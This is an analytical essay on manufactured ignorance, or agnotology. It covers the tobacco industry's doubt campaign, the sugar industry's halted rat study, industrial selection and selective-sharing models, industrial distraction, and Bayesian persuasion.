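In 1953 Ernest Wynder and his colleagues at the Sloan-Kettering Institute reported that tobacco tar painted on the skin of mice caused fatal cancers. The American press covered the story, and on 15 December the presidents of four tobacco companies met John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In *To Know or Better Not to*, Fernández Pinto describes the campaign that followed. The companies founded a Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they promised to support research on smoking and health, and stressed that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. More than half of the committee's first-year budget went to Hill & Knowlton.

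The tobacco industry's campaign relied on demanding more certainty than any available method could provide. It did not depend on faking data, because all scientific results are uncertain to some degree. In his chapter of *Agnotology*, Proctor describes how the industry's objections fitted together. Its spokesmen called epidemiology "mere statistics" and dismissed the damaged lungs that doctors found at autopsy as anecdotes. When tar gave mice cancer, they conceded only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". They said laboratory experiments would settle the matter, but smokers take twenty years or more to develop cancer, and rats do not live that long. Only an experiment on people would have met their standard, and that would have been unethical.

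Each of these objections has some merit. Observational studies can mislead, and results in mice may not apply to people. But the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that they would all point to smoking by mistake. The industry avoided having to explain this agreement by judging each kind separately.

The tobacco industry also needed the public to see an ongoing scientific debate. American broadcasters had to include opposing views on controversial issues, so whenever a programme linked smoking to lung cancer, industry lawyers asked for equal time and supplied a list of "independent" experts. Viewers who saw one scientist on each side could easily conclude that scientists were evenly divided.

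The best-known evidence of intent is a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which says "Doubt is our product" and explains that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The memo is very direct evidence, but it comes from one company, sixteen years after the meeting with Hill. The industry's treatment of Takeshi Hirayama is at least as strong evidence. After he published research on the dangers of second-hand smoke in 1981, the industry publicly accused him of serious statistical errors, even though its own researchers had found that his results were correct.

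The industry's lawyers and expert witnesses have told many juries that the companies never denied the hazards and only asked for better evidence, and that smokers had always known the risks. Kenneth Ludmerer, a medical historian who often testified for the industry, said under cross-examination that there was "room for responsible disagreement" even after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. Both claims in this defence can be true at once, since people sometimes suspect a danger long before scientists prove it. However, the defence does not explain the Hirayama affair, because a company that only wants better evidence has no reason to attack a result that its own researchers have confirmed.

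David Michaels, who wrote the chapter of *Agnotology* called "Manufactured Uncertainty", has traced the same technique in other industries. He points out that scientists are rarely certain and must judge by the weight of the evidence, so uncertainty does not mean the science is flawed. One of his cases is Merck's painkiller Vioxx. In a trial that began in 1999, patients on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as patients on an older drug, Aleve. Merck's scientists suggested that Vioxx was harmless and that Aleve protected the heart. Fernández Pinto quotes Michaels's reply that no drug had ever been shown to cut the risk of heart attack by 80 per cent, and that scientists who honestly believed this should have lobbied for everyone to be given Aleve.

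Michaels infers intent from how implausible the explanation was. That is weaker evidence than a memo, because people who have worked on a product for years can honestly believe unlikely things in its favour. In the dispute over climate change there is a memo, in which the political consultant Frank Luntz advised the Republican Party that people would change their views if they thought the science was settled. He wrote that the party should therefore "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate".

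### Paying for research on other causes

The tobacco committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, also gave a great deal of money to scientists at major universities. Its grants covered heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous tension and environmental factors. In 1954 the surgeon Alton Ochsner complained that the most important questions, about how to make smoking less deadly, were apparently off limits. Proctor found that grants rarely went to anyone who knew much about tobacco and health.

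R. J. Reynolds, one of the largest tobacco companies, later ran its own research programme. According to History News Network's *Have Corporations Captured Social Science Research through Donations?*, the company spent more than $45 million in the 1970s and 1980s on research into the causes of cancer and other degenerative diseases, at universities including Harvard and Yale. The researchers studied genetics, stress, personality and environmental toxins. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, directed the programme after he retired in 1979.

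Much of this research may have been good, and a scientist who took the money could reasonably hope it would save lives. Philosophers call the technique *industrial distraction* and have built formal models of how it misleads people even when every study is accurate.

Intent is harder to prove here than in the campaign for doubt. History News Network describes the company as "slyly reorienting the scientific debate" away from smoking, but cites no internal document as evidence. The programme's size and topics would also fit a company that wanted a good reputation or sincerely hoped to find another cause. The scientists in charge may well have been sincere. Seitz thought cancer was genetic in origin, and so did Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and the first scientific director of the industry's joint committee. The industry chose Little because he already doubted the epidemiology.

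The case against the joint council is stronger than the case against R. J. Reynolds's separate university programme, because the council's lawyers screened every grant application with future lawsuits in mind, even though it had a scientific advisory board that could have judged the proposals on their merits. The screening alone does not prove that the lawyers rejected research on smoking, since a company that expects to be sued might ask lawyers to check everything it does. But the screening and the list of funded topics together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

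Fernández Pinto notes that charities and governments also fund research on chosen topics, such as HIV or Alzheimer's disease, and nobody accuses them of manufacturing ignorance. In her view, the tobacco industry differed because it wanted to appear interested in scientific progress while obstructing it.

### Stopping a study

In the 1960s scientists disagreed about whether sucrose, or table sugar, raised blood levels of triglycerides, a type of fat, more than starch did. The dispute mattered because of a possible link to heart disease. The Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade body, secretly funded a 1967 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that discounted the evidence against sucrose. The review also mentioned signs that the effect of diet on blood fats might depend on gut bacteria.

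The foundation decided to look into this. W. F. R. Pover led the resulting study, Project 259, at the University of Birmingham from 1968. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses the foundation's internal documents to reconstruct what happened to the study.

Pover used germ-free rats, which he raised in isolators so that they had almost no contact with bacteria. He gave them a high-sugar diet and compared their blood with that of rats on a basic diet of cereal, soybean meal, fish meal and yeast. He then planned to expose the germ-free rats to ordinary bacteria and give them the sugar again. If their triglycerides rose only once they had bacteria, bacteria must have been involved in sugar's effect on triglycerides. He also intended to test a high-starch diet.

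In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on sugar, with no overlap between their figures and those of the rats on the basic diet. This suggested that sugar would raise triglycerides in ordinary rats, which have gut bacteria. The comparison could not establish this by itself, because the rats on the basic diet were ordinary ones, so the two groups differed in both diet and bacteria. Pover needed the next stage to separate the two effects.

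A preliminary experiment had already produced another unwelcome result. The urine of rats fed sucrose contained less of a substance that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on the basic diet. Other scientists had associated high levels of this enzyme with bladder cancer, but nobody had seen a tumour, so the connection between sucrose and cancer was indirect. In 1969 the foundation's own report called the finding one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sucrose and rats fed starch.

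By then the foundation had become the International Sugar Research Foundation. It had paid Pover $29,304 over 27 months, but late equipment had delayed him and he needed about twelve more weeks. On 10 September 1970 John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, reported to industry executives on the usefulness of its projects and rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not fund the extra weeks. Kearns and colleagues could not find any published results.

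They point out that the sugar industry had reason to worry. Under a 1958 American law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its official status as generally safe. In October 1969, the Food and Drug Administration had used this power against cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that had taken customers from sugar, after rats developed bladder tumours.

The evidence of intent therefore consists of a motive, the timing and Hickson's verdict. No document records that the foundation stopped the study because of what it might find. Kearns and colleagues say it is "plausible" that the foundation expected its decision to prevent publication, but that it is unclear why nothing appeared. Pover may have failed to find other funding, or finished the work but been unable to publish it. Their university was less careful and headlined its press release *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health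 Risks of Sucrose* (UCSF, 2017).

The Sugar Association (2017) denied the charge, saying its archives showed that the study ended because it was late, over budget and affected by the foundation's reorganization. There had also been plans to continue the study with money from the British Nutrition Foundation, but for unknown reasons this did not happen.

Parts of this reply fit the account by Kearns and colleagues, who also mention the delay and describe Hickson's report as part of the move to the new organization. The cost is less convincing as a reason. At Pover's average rate of spending, twelve more weeks would have cost around $3,000, which is not much to complete a study that had already cost nearly ten times that. The claim about the British Nutrition Foundation matters most, because if a new sponsor really was ready to take over, the sugar foundation had no reason to think that its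 withdrawal would bury the results. But the association's statement describes the archive documents without reproducing them, and Kearns and colleagues found only that Pover hoped for other support. On the present evidence, the results more likely than not made the decision to withdraw easier, but this is well short of proof that they caused it.

In a related dispute over the 1967 review, Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, challenged the idea that the industry's payments to Harvard nutrition scientists had derailed American dietary policy. They argued that there was no "smoking gun", according to CUNY SPH's summary, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *The sugar industry’s influence on policy*, replied that these critics had relied on news stories, press releases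 and a podcast instead of the peer-reviewed papers. Even if Johns and Oppenheimer are right about the review, their argument does not settle why Project 259 ended.

### Secrecy

Companies can also withhold what they know. Kearns and colleagues cite historical work showing that the tobacco industry's research on its own products was often decades ahead of outside science, and that the industry did not publish results that went against its interests.

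Governments produce ignorance openly when they classify documents, because the intent to hide the information is clear. Their purpose may still have nothing to do with the people who end up ignorant. The military classified data on the magnetic stripes on the sea floor, but not in order to hold back geology. This kind of secrecy is almost the reverse of Project 259, where the results eventually came out but the reason for stopping did not.

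Outsiders may not know there is something to ask about. Proctor taught at Pennsylvania State University for almost twelve years before he came across a department there called "Undersea Warfare". He does not know how many of his colleagues had heard of it.

*Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020) includes a conversation between Proctor and Peter Galison, a historian of science who has written on censorship and classified knowledge. Galison rejects the common comparison between state secrecy and personal privacy. Privacy protects weak individuals from powerful institutions, and he sees no reason to give the state or a corporation the same protection. But he does not want to publish everything, because he says the world would be much worse if anyone could easily learn how to build weapons of mass destruction or bring down the electricity grid. He thinks people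 have to judge each case, as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* did when they published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, knowing that the government could prosecute them.

Galison is most worried about secrets that pass from governments to companies. Americans have been able to request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act since the 1960s, but he says the private firms that run much of the country's nuclear weapons complex are far more closed than the Department of Energy ever was. Companies can also sell the government information that the law forbids it to collect itself. If he is right, the public is losing a formal way of asking what officials are withholding.

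Proctor adds that demands for openness can also serve a company. He says Philip Morris was behind two American laws of 1999–2000 that opened the data from publicly funded research to inspection. Tobacco companies could then reanalyze government scientists' raw data to look for weaknesses, while keeping their own data private.

In *Ignorance Unmasked*, their second collection on the subject, Proctor and Schiebinger (2025) bring together essays on the gun industry's deceptions, "sugar and meat agnotology", climate change, the origins of free-market fundamentalism, deep fakes and the spread of misinformation by algorithms. Galison contributes again, as do Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote about climate science in the first collection. The new book extends the study of manufactured ignorance well beyond tobacco and puts more weight on how false claims circulate. It also covers data obsolescence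 and the ignorance that military trauma produces. Data can become unreadable without anyone wanting that, so distinguishing deliberate from accidental ignorance matters more as the subject widens.

### A test that does not depend on motives

The philosopher Martin Carrier accepts that intent defines manufactured ignorance, but thinks that looking for intent is a poor way to detect it. People hide their motives, and each side in a dispute can accuse the other of having an interest. For example, opponents of climate policy say that renewable energy companies exaggerate the danger to attract subsidies.

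*Agnotological Challenges* (Carrier 2017) proposes looking at the studies themselves. A study's design makes it sensitive to some questions and not others. Carrier calls it *false advertising* when researchers present their study as an answer to a question it was not designed to answer and do not acknowledge the difference. Anyone who has the published study can check for this. He compares the method to the search for planets around other stars. Astronomers define a planet as a body that orbits a star, but they find one by its effect on the star's motion.

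His main example, in a chapter of Kourany and Carrier's book, is bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics that resembles oestrogen. The industry tested it on a strain of rat that was said to be rather insensitive to oestrogen. Such a test has a legitimate use, because if even these rats became ill, regulators could be fairly confident that they were not banning a harmless product. But the industry used healthy rats as evidence of safety, even though good health in this strain says little about whether the chemical is safe for people.

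In a 2004 review sponsored by the American Plastics Council, George Gray and colleagues defended the industry's research. They said the industry had used a standard commercial strain, while Frederick vom Saal, a leading critic of bisphenol A, had used rats he bred himself. They added that his rats might have been *over*sensitive and that nobody could check because the strain no longer existed. Carrier replies that this may be a fair criticism of vom Saal, but it does not show that the industry's rats had normal sensitivity. Without showing that, Gray and colleagues were not entitled to conclude that low doses would have no effect on people.

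This exchange also explains why Carrier rejects a rival test by Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner. They look for dissenting research that breaks established standards in a way that moves risk from producers to the public. In the bisphenol dispute, each side accused the other of breaking the standards. Carrier also argues that their test would condemn the European authorities who approved swine flu vaccines with reduced testing in 2009, although they were trying to protect the public and did not disguise this.

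Carrier's test also applies to critics of industry. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats fed genetically modified maize and the weedkiller Roundup had more tumours. Their groups of rats were large enough to study toxic effects, but studying cancer would have required groups five times the size and a strain less prone to tumours. Carrier concludes that they designed a toxicity study and presented it as a cancer study. The journal retracted the paper, though its editor found no evidence of fraud.

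The tobacco industry's research council is a good case for trying the test. Carrier counts tobacco as false advertising, and the council's public promises show why. The industry told newspaper readers that it would support research into whether smoking was harmful. Proctor, whom Fernández Pinto quotes, judged that the council "wasn't designed to explore whether, how, or to what extent smoking causes illness". The council's design did not match the promise, and the industry did not admit this. The advertisement and the list of grants are enough to reach this verdict, without the 1969 memo.

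But the false advertising was in the programme as a whole. A geneticist who took the council's money, studied heredity and reported on heredity did not falsely advertise anything, and neither did the scientists at Harvard and Yale. Applying Carrier's test to each of their papers would reveal no false advertising, so for industrial distraction the test has to cover what the sponsor says about the research.

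Carrier's test cannot be applied to Project 259, because Pover published no conclusion to compare with his design. Classified research has the same problem. The test can also give a positive result where nobody meant to mislead. The Louisiana activists used buckets, which can detect a short peak of benzene, to suggest a breach of a standard based on averages. Unless they explained the difference, Carrier would have to call this false advertising, even though they were trying to expose a gap. His test is good at identifying misleading studies, but these are not the same as ignorance produced on purpose.

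### Who decides what is suspect

Fernández Pinto identifies five practices in the tobacco industry's campaign: emphasizing uncertainty, supporting friendly research, recruiting distinguished scientists, publicizing results widely and attacking unfavourable work. All five are normal in science, where researchers routinely admit uncertainty, compete for eminent colleagues and criticize each other's results. Showing that the industry did something wrong therefore requires a view of what research ought to achieve as well as a description of what the industry did.

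In *Tensions in agnotology* (2015), Fernández Pinto argues that scholars of ignorance do have such views but leave them implicit, and that these views are in tension with their descriptive accounts. Her thesis, *Learning from Ignorance* (2014), had already called for a well-articulated way of evaluating privately funded research. This is a fair demand, because calling the grants for research on heredity a distraction assumes that the money should have gone to research on smoking. That assumption is easy to defend for tobacco, given how many people smoking killed. For a product whose dangers are less certain, critics would have to argue for their priorities rather than simply call the research manufactured ignorance.

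De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, raises a more practical worry, which she and Kristen Intemann developed earlier in their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*. She agrees that the tobacco companies acted in bad faith, but the documents that proved it became public many years later, after most of the damage had been done. Preventing such damage requires an early, reliable sign of bad faith, and she thinks nobody has found one.

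Some philosophers have suggested watching for financial conflicts of interest, appeals to the public instead of to other scientists, and criticism that offers no alternative theory. De Melo-Martín answers that honest researchers often have financial interests, and that people whom scientists do not take seriously may have to go to the public. These warning signs fit the Louisiana residents well, since they had something to gain, took their samples to the public, and criticized the official monitoring without a complete theory of what was making them ill.

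The harm an unreliable sign of suspect research can do depends on how people respond to it. If scientists only examine the suspect research more closely, they waste some time on good studies, which de Melo-Martín thinks is tolerable. If they ignore the research or try to prevent it, they may silence people with good objections, especially those from groups poorly represented in science. She also doubts that such measures would work against a rich sponsor, who can pay for research privately and publicize it whatever scientists do.

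Carrier thinks de Melo-Martín and Intemann are too generous to dissent. One of their examples is Andrew Wakefield, who suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Wakefield had manipulated his data, and a third of the children he reported as autistic had no such diagnosis. He also consulted for a law firm that represented parents in lawsuits over the vaccine. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that his study had a benefit, because other scientists responded by strengthening the evidence that vaccines are safe. Carrier replies that vaccination rates fell and measles broke out, and that the later research only limited the harm. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's reasoning would also give the tobacco industry credit for the studies that refuted its claims.

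Carrier is right about Wakefield, but his reply leaves a practical difficulty. Only later investigations revealed what Wakefield had done, and a rule strict enough to stop him in 1998 might also have stopped honest researchers with small studies and alarming results. Carrier's remedy is fairly mild. He wants scientists to acknowledge the limits of their studies and conduct others with different designs, and he would drop a line of argument only where a study's design clearly does not match the use made of it. De Melo-Martín has little reason to object to the first two measures. She and Carrier disagree mainly about how often the third would go wrong, and neither offers a count of cases that would settle the question.

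She also questions how much manufactured doubt changes what people do. In a survey she cites, 77 per cent of Germans considered climate change a global emergency, but only 44 per cent fully agreed that each person is responsible and should behave in a climate-friendly way. People can accept the science and still oppose a policy because of its cost or unfairness, and better information will not resolve that disagreement. Her argument is more persuasive for climate policy than for smoking. A smoker's decision about whether to quit depends much more directly on knowing the risk, and the tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on that risk.

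## How accurate studies add up to misleading evidence

The geneticists who studied heredity with tobacco money could report their results truthfully and still help to mislead people about smoking. In such cases, people get the wrong impression because of which studies exist and which of them reach the public. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how this happens.

Suppose half the laboratories testing a drug use method X, which gives favourable results 70 per cent of the time, and half use method Y, which gives favourable results 30 per cent of the time. If they all publish equally often, 50 per cent of the results are favourable. The manufacturer then gives the X laboratories enough money to triple their output. Three in four studies now come from X, and 60 per cent of the results are favourable, though no laboratory has changed its method.

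The imbalance can grow if young researchers learn their methods from whoever produces the most studies. Three in four new laboratories will then use X. If the company still triples X's output once these laboratories have replaced the old ones, X will account for nine in ten studies, and 66 per cent of all results will be favourable. That percentage cannot exceed 70, because 70 per cent is the rate for X alone.

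### Paying for a method

In *industrial selection*, a company shifts a field's findings by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour the company. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, come before most heart attacks, so it seemed reasonable that a drug that suppressed them would prevent heart attacks. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed this in 1979, but warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients died.

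Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. Suppression is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers could show in days or weeks that a drug suppressed arrhythmias, but showing a difference in survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organized a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure deaths. Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present their views. During the early 1980s, using the surrogate endpoint gradually became the normal method, even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle found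 signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 a large randomized trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and made patients much more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. They do not think industry money corrupted the researchers. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

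Holman and Bruner built a computer model that rules out unconscious influence by giving funding no direct effect on what anyone believes or how anyone works. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In each round, every researcher picks the option she thinks is better and uses it 50 to 100 times. She then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

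Researchers in the model also use different methods. Each method has its own success rates for the drug and for no drug, which the program draws at random from around the true values, so some methods make the drug look better than no drug. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. The company funds any researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials in every round.

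Holman and Bruner varied how much the researchers' methods differed and how much the company paid. Greater variety in methods made the community less likely to settle on the better option, even without the company. Company funding reduced the likelihood further, and more funding had a larger effect. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no effect because it had no favourable researchers to choose.

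Adding an independent public funder can increase the bias. In one version of the model, a public agency funds every researcher who runs at least 75 trials a round. Researchers start at between 50 and 100 trials, so about half of them qualify without help. If the company pays for 20 extra trials, a researcher needs only 55 of her own, and about nine in ten start with at least that many. The agency therefore also funds most of the researchers the company supports, without intending to help the company. The community did much better when the agency ignored the trials that industry had paid for. Holman and Bruner point out that many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

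In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that no company could know in advance which way each scientist's method leans, and they suspect that assuming such knowledge produces the result. They built a model with 100 scientists in which the company starts without this knowledge. It funds some scientists and becomes more likely to fund them again if it likes their findings. Half of its choices are random, so it keeps trying new people. When the scientists' methods varied enough, the company could still turn the community against the correct hypothesis.

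This is less surprising than it sounds, because in their model only scientists with funding produce results, so a company that is the sole funder controls all the evidence. Their simulations with two funders are more informative. When the second funder chose scientists at random, the scientists' methods had to vary more before the company could pull the community towards the wrong answer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto therefore suggest trying lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. They also doubt that a real agency could ignore industry-funded work, because it would have to identify that work, and scientists often fail to disclose their funding properly.

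Reducing the variety of methods can also weaken industrial selection. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market already do this. But such rules help only if the regulator chooses a good method. If the Food and Drug Administration had required companies to show only that their drugs suppressed arrhythmias, every company would have had to make the mistake.

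Data on real research fit the idea of industrial selection but do not establish it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, of clinical research. These meta-analyses found that industry-sponsored studies were significantly more likely to favour the sponsor, yet their methods were at least as good as those of independent studies by the usual measures. Selection would produce this pattern, because a company that can choose among competent researchers does not need sloppy ones. But so would other practices that ordinary quality checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an old one, or leaving unfavourable results unpublished. Separating these explanations would require comparing researchers' methods before and after they received the money. Holman and Bruner did this for Morganroth, but one career is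 very little evidence.

### Passing on only some results

A company can mislead people without funding any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) study *selective sharing*, in which a propagandist publicizes only the results from independent scientists that suit him. The tobacco industry's research committee did this in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable research.

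The scientists in their model compare two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, for example 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and all the scientists update their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Those who favour A use A, which produces no new evidence about B.

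The policy makers do no experiments and start out sceptical of B. They listen to some of the scientists and to the propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on all the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. He doesn't make up any results, and the scientists never hear from him. In many of the simulations, all the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident that B was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that A was.

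In one example, twenty scientists each try B ten times a round. By chance, B will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26 per cent of these small studies, which gives the propagandist about five studies to publicize each round. Because B's true success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent, each success counts for B as much as each failure counts against it, so a policy maker can keep a running total of successes minus failures. An average study adds one to her total, and an average unfavourable study subtracts about three, so the propagandist subtracts about sixteen a round. If she listens to ten of the scientists, their studies add ten, and her total falls by six. That cuts the odds she gives to B to about 30 per cent of what they were. She would have to listen to sixteen of the twenty scientists to offset the propagandist's studies.

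The propagandist is powerful partly because a policy maker may hear about the same study twice, once from him and once from the scientist who did it. Weatherall and colleagues ran the model again without this double counting and found the propagandist weaker but still effective. In the example with twenty scientists, the policy maker would then need to listen to about nine of them to offset his influence.

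Larger studies give the propagandist far fewer misleading results to use. If each scientist tried B 100 times a round instead of ten, about 13 per cent of the studies would be unfavourable by chance, and at 1,000 times fewer than one in 1,000 would be. A bigger difference between the treatments also makes such results rarer. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because a policy maker may have time to listen to only a few of them, while the propagandist gets more misleading results to use. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a funder worried about propaganda should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

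They also modelled a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the results he likes. He does best by making each experiment as small as possible. If he can run 1,000 trials of B, he can call each one a separate study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. Selective sharing is still often the better strategy for him, because other people pay for the research and nobody can dismiss it as industry science.

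Journalists who try to be fair can have a similar effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source. The journalist reported one result for each side in every round, much as American broadcasting rules once required. The results favouring B were stronger on average, so the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

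Weatherall and colleagues believe their model strengthens the case that tobacco propaganda delayed regulation. The model shows that this kind of propaganda could work, but they did not fit the model to data on what smokers or legislators believed. They acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture and that the industry made large political contributions, either of which might have slowed regulation anyway. The model leaves both out, so it cannot show how much of the delay the propaganda caused.

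### True facts about another cause

By the time governments began considering regulating sugary drinks, the evidence that the drinks contribute to obesity was too strong for Coca-Cola to deny outright. The company paid for research on exercise and publicized it widely. One group it funded, the Global Energy Balance Network, promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published a report on the company's influence. The group did not accuse the researchers of fraud or poor work, and exercise does affect health.

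*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses this case to show how industrial distraction changes what people believe. It models a single learner who reasons with a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the paper's example, the probability of an increase in obesity is 0.9 if two causes are present, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is.

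The learner starts with 0.6 confidence that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 that inactivity does. She then learns that obesity has increased. Either claim would help explain this, so her confidence in both rises, to 0.77 for drinks. Next she learns that inactivity definitely leads to obesity. Because this helps explain the increase without drinks, her confidence that drinks are a cause drops to 0.63. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. In the same way, someone who is sneezing suspects a cold less after hearing that the pollen count is high.

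O'Connor and Freeborn also let the learner revise how strong each cause is. At first she thinks heavy consumption of sugary drinks would increase obesity with probability 0.8, even in an active population. She then concludes from new research that inactivity is a stronger cause than she had thought. If her overall estimate of the chance of an increase stays the same, she has to attribute less of it to the drinks, and the 0.8 falls to 0.5.

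This large drop depends on the learner holding fixed how common each cause is, how likely an increase in obesity is overall, and how likely it would be with neither cause present. O'Connor and Freeborn say that without so many assumptions the problem would have no definite answer. They also treat the two causes as independent, though people who drink a lot of soda might also exercise less. Explaining away can also reverse. If sugary drinks and inactivity caused obesity only in combination, evidence of inactivity would make the learner suspect the drinks *more*.

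One might also doubt that the learner made a mistake, since she learned something true about inactivity and reasoned correctly from it. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company chooses a cause the public is not already thinking about, and that people end up with too much information about it and too little about the product. This seems right, but it means the explanation depends on more than the causal network. Any true fact can occasionally mislead a careful person, as the fact about inactivity does here, since sugary drinks really are a cause. A company makes this happen regularly by choosing which facts to publicize. Industrial distraction therefore closely resembles selective sharing, except that the propagandist selects among topics instead of among results on one topic.

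Besides distracting causes, O'Connor and Freeborn describe *distracting mitigations*, supposed remedies that make a product seem less harmful. For example, the sugar industry promoted research into a vaccine against tooth decay. In O'Connor and Freeborn's model, a learner who sees tooth decay increasing is 0.93 confident that sugar causes it, but her confidence falls to 0.75 if she comes to believe, wrongly, that an effective vaccine exists. This kind of distraction usually depends on a false or exaggerated claim, because a remedy that worked would remove the harm.

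*Distracting effects* are side effects of a policy the company opposes. Scientists have real concerns about how offshore wind farms affect whales, and American politicians backed by oil and gas interests have used these concerns against wind power. Suppose that wind power has a 0.8 chance of reducing the effects of global warming, worth +1, and a 0.5 chance of harming birds, worth −1. Its expected value is 0.3. If new research raises the chance of harm to birds to 0.9, the value falls to −0.1 and the policy looks like a mistake, although its expected benefit to the climate is the same. The calculation leaves out the harm that fossil fuels do to birds, which O'Connor and Freeborn say is much more serious.

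These probabilities are illustrations. O'Connor and Freeborn did not measure what people believed before and after Coca-Cola's campaign, so the size of its effect is unknown. They add that journalists, social media algorithms and scientists' own interests can distort people's beliefs about causes in the same way without anyone intending it.

Researchers have begun to look for industrial selection and industrial distraction in the technology industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies have steered research on misinformation and polarization away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. In one recent example, industry research attributed some of the harm from social media to people's negative attitudes towards it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) uses public data to trace authors', editors'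 and reviewers' ties to industry, and reports that research with such ties is biased towards certain topics. This pattern could result from companies selecting researchers or trying to distract the public, or from scientists who already prefer those topics seeking out the companies. A difference in topics also does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

### When the audience knows

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model reason correctly except that they treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. Suppose a policy maker knows that twenty scientists have each tried treatment B ten times, and that the propagandist sends her every study unfavourable to B. She should expect about five studies from him if B is the better treatment and about ten if it is the worse one. If only five arrive, she can conclude that B is probably better, even though all five are unfavourable to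 it.

She can reason like this only if she knows how many studies there are and how he chooses among them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might adjust for exaggerated or filtered evidence in a similar way, but they warn that some seemingly sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

Knowing exactly how someone chose the research does not give full protection. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent, so with no further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires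 him to report everything he finds, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

If the investigation revealed the truth every time, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
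| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. Her beliefs are accurate throughout. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for the 60 per cent who are flagged and at zero for the 40 per cent who are cleared, which averages to her initial 0.3. Bayes's rule requires this average to stay the same, but it does not determine how often her belief reaches the level at which she convicts, and the prosecutor designs the investigation around that level.

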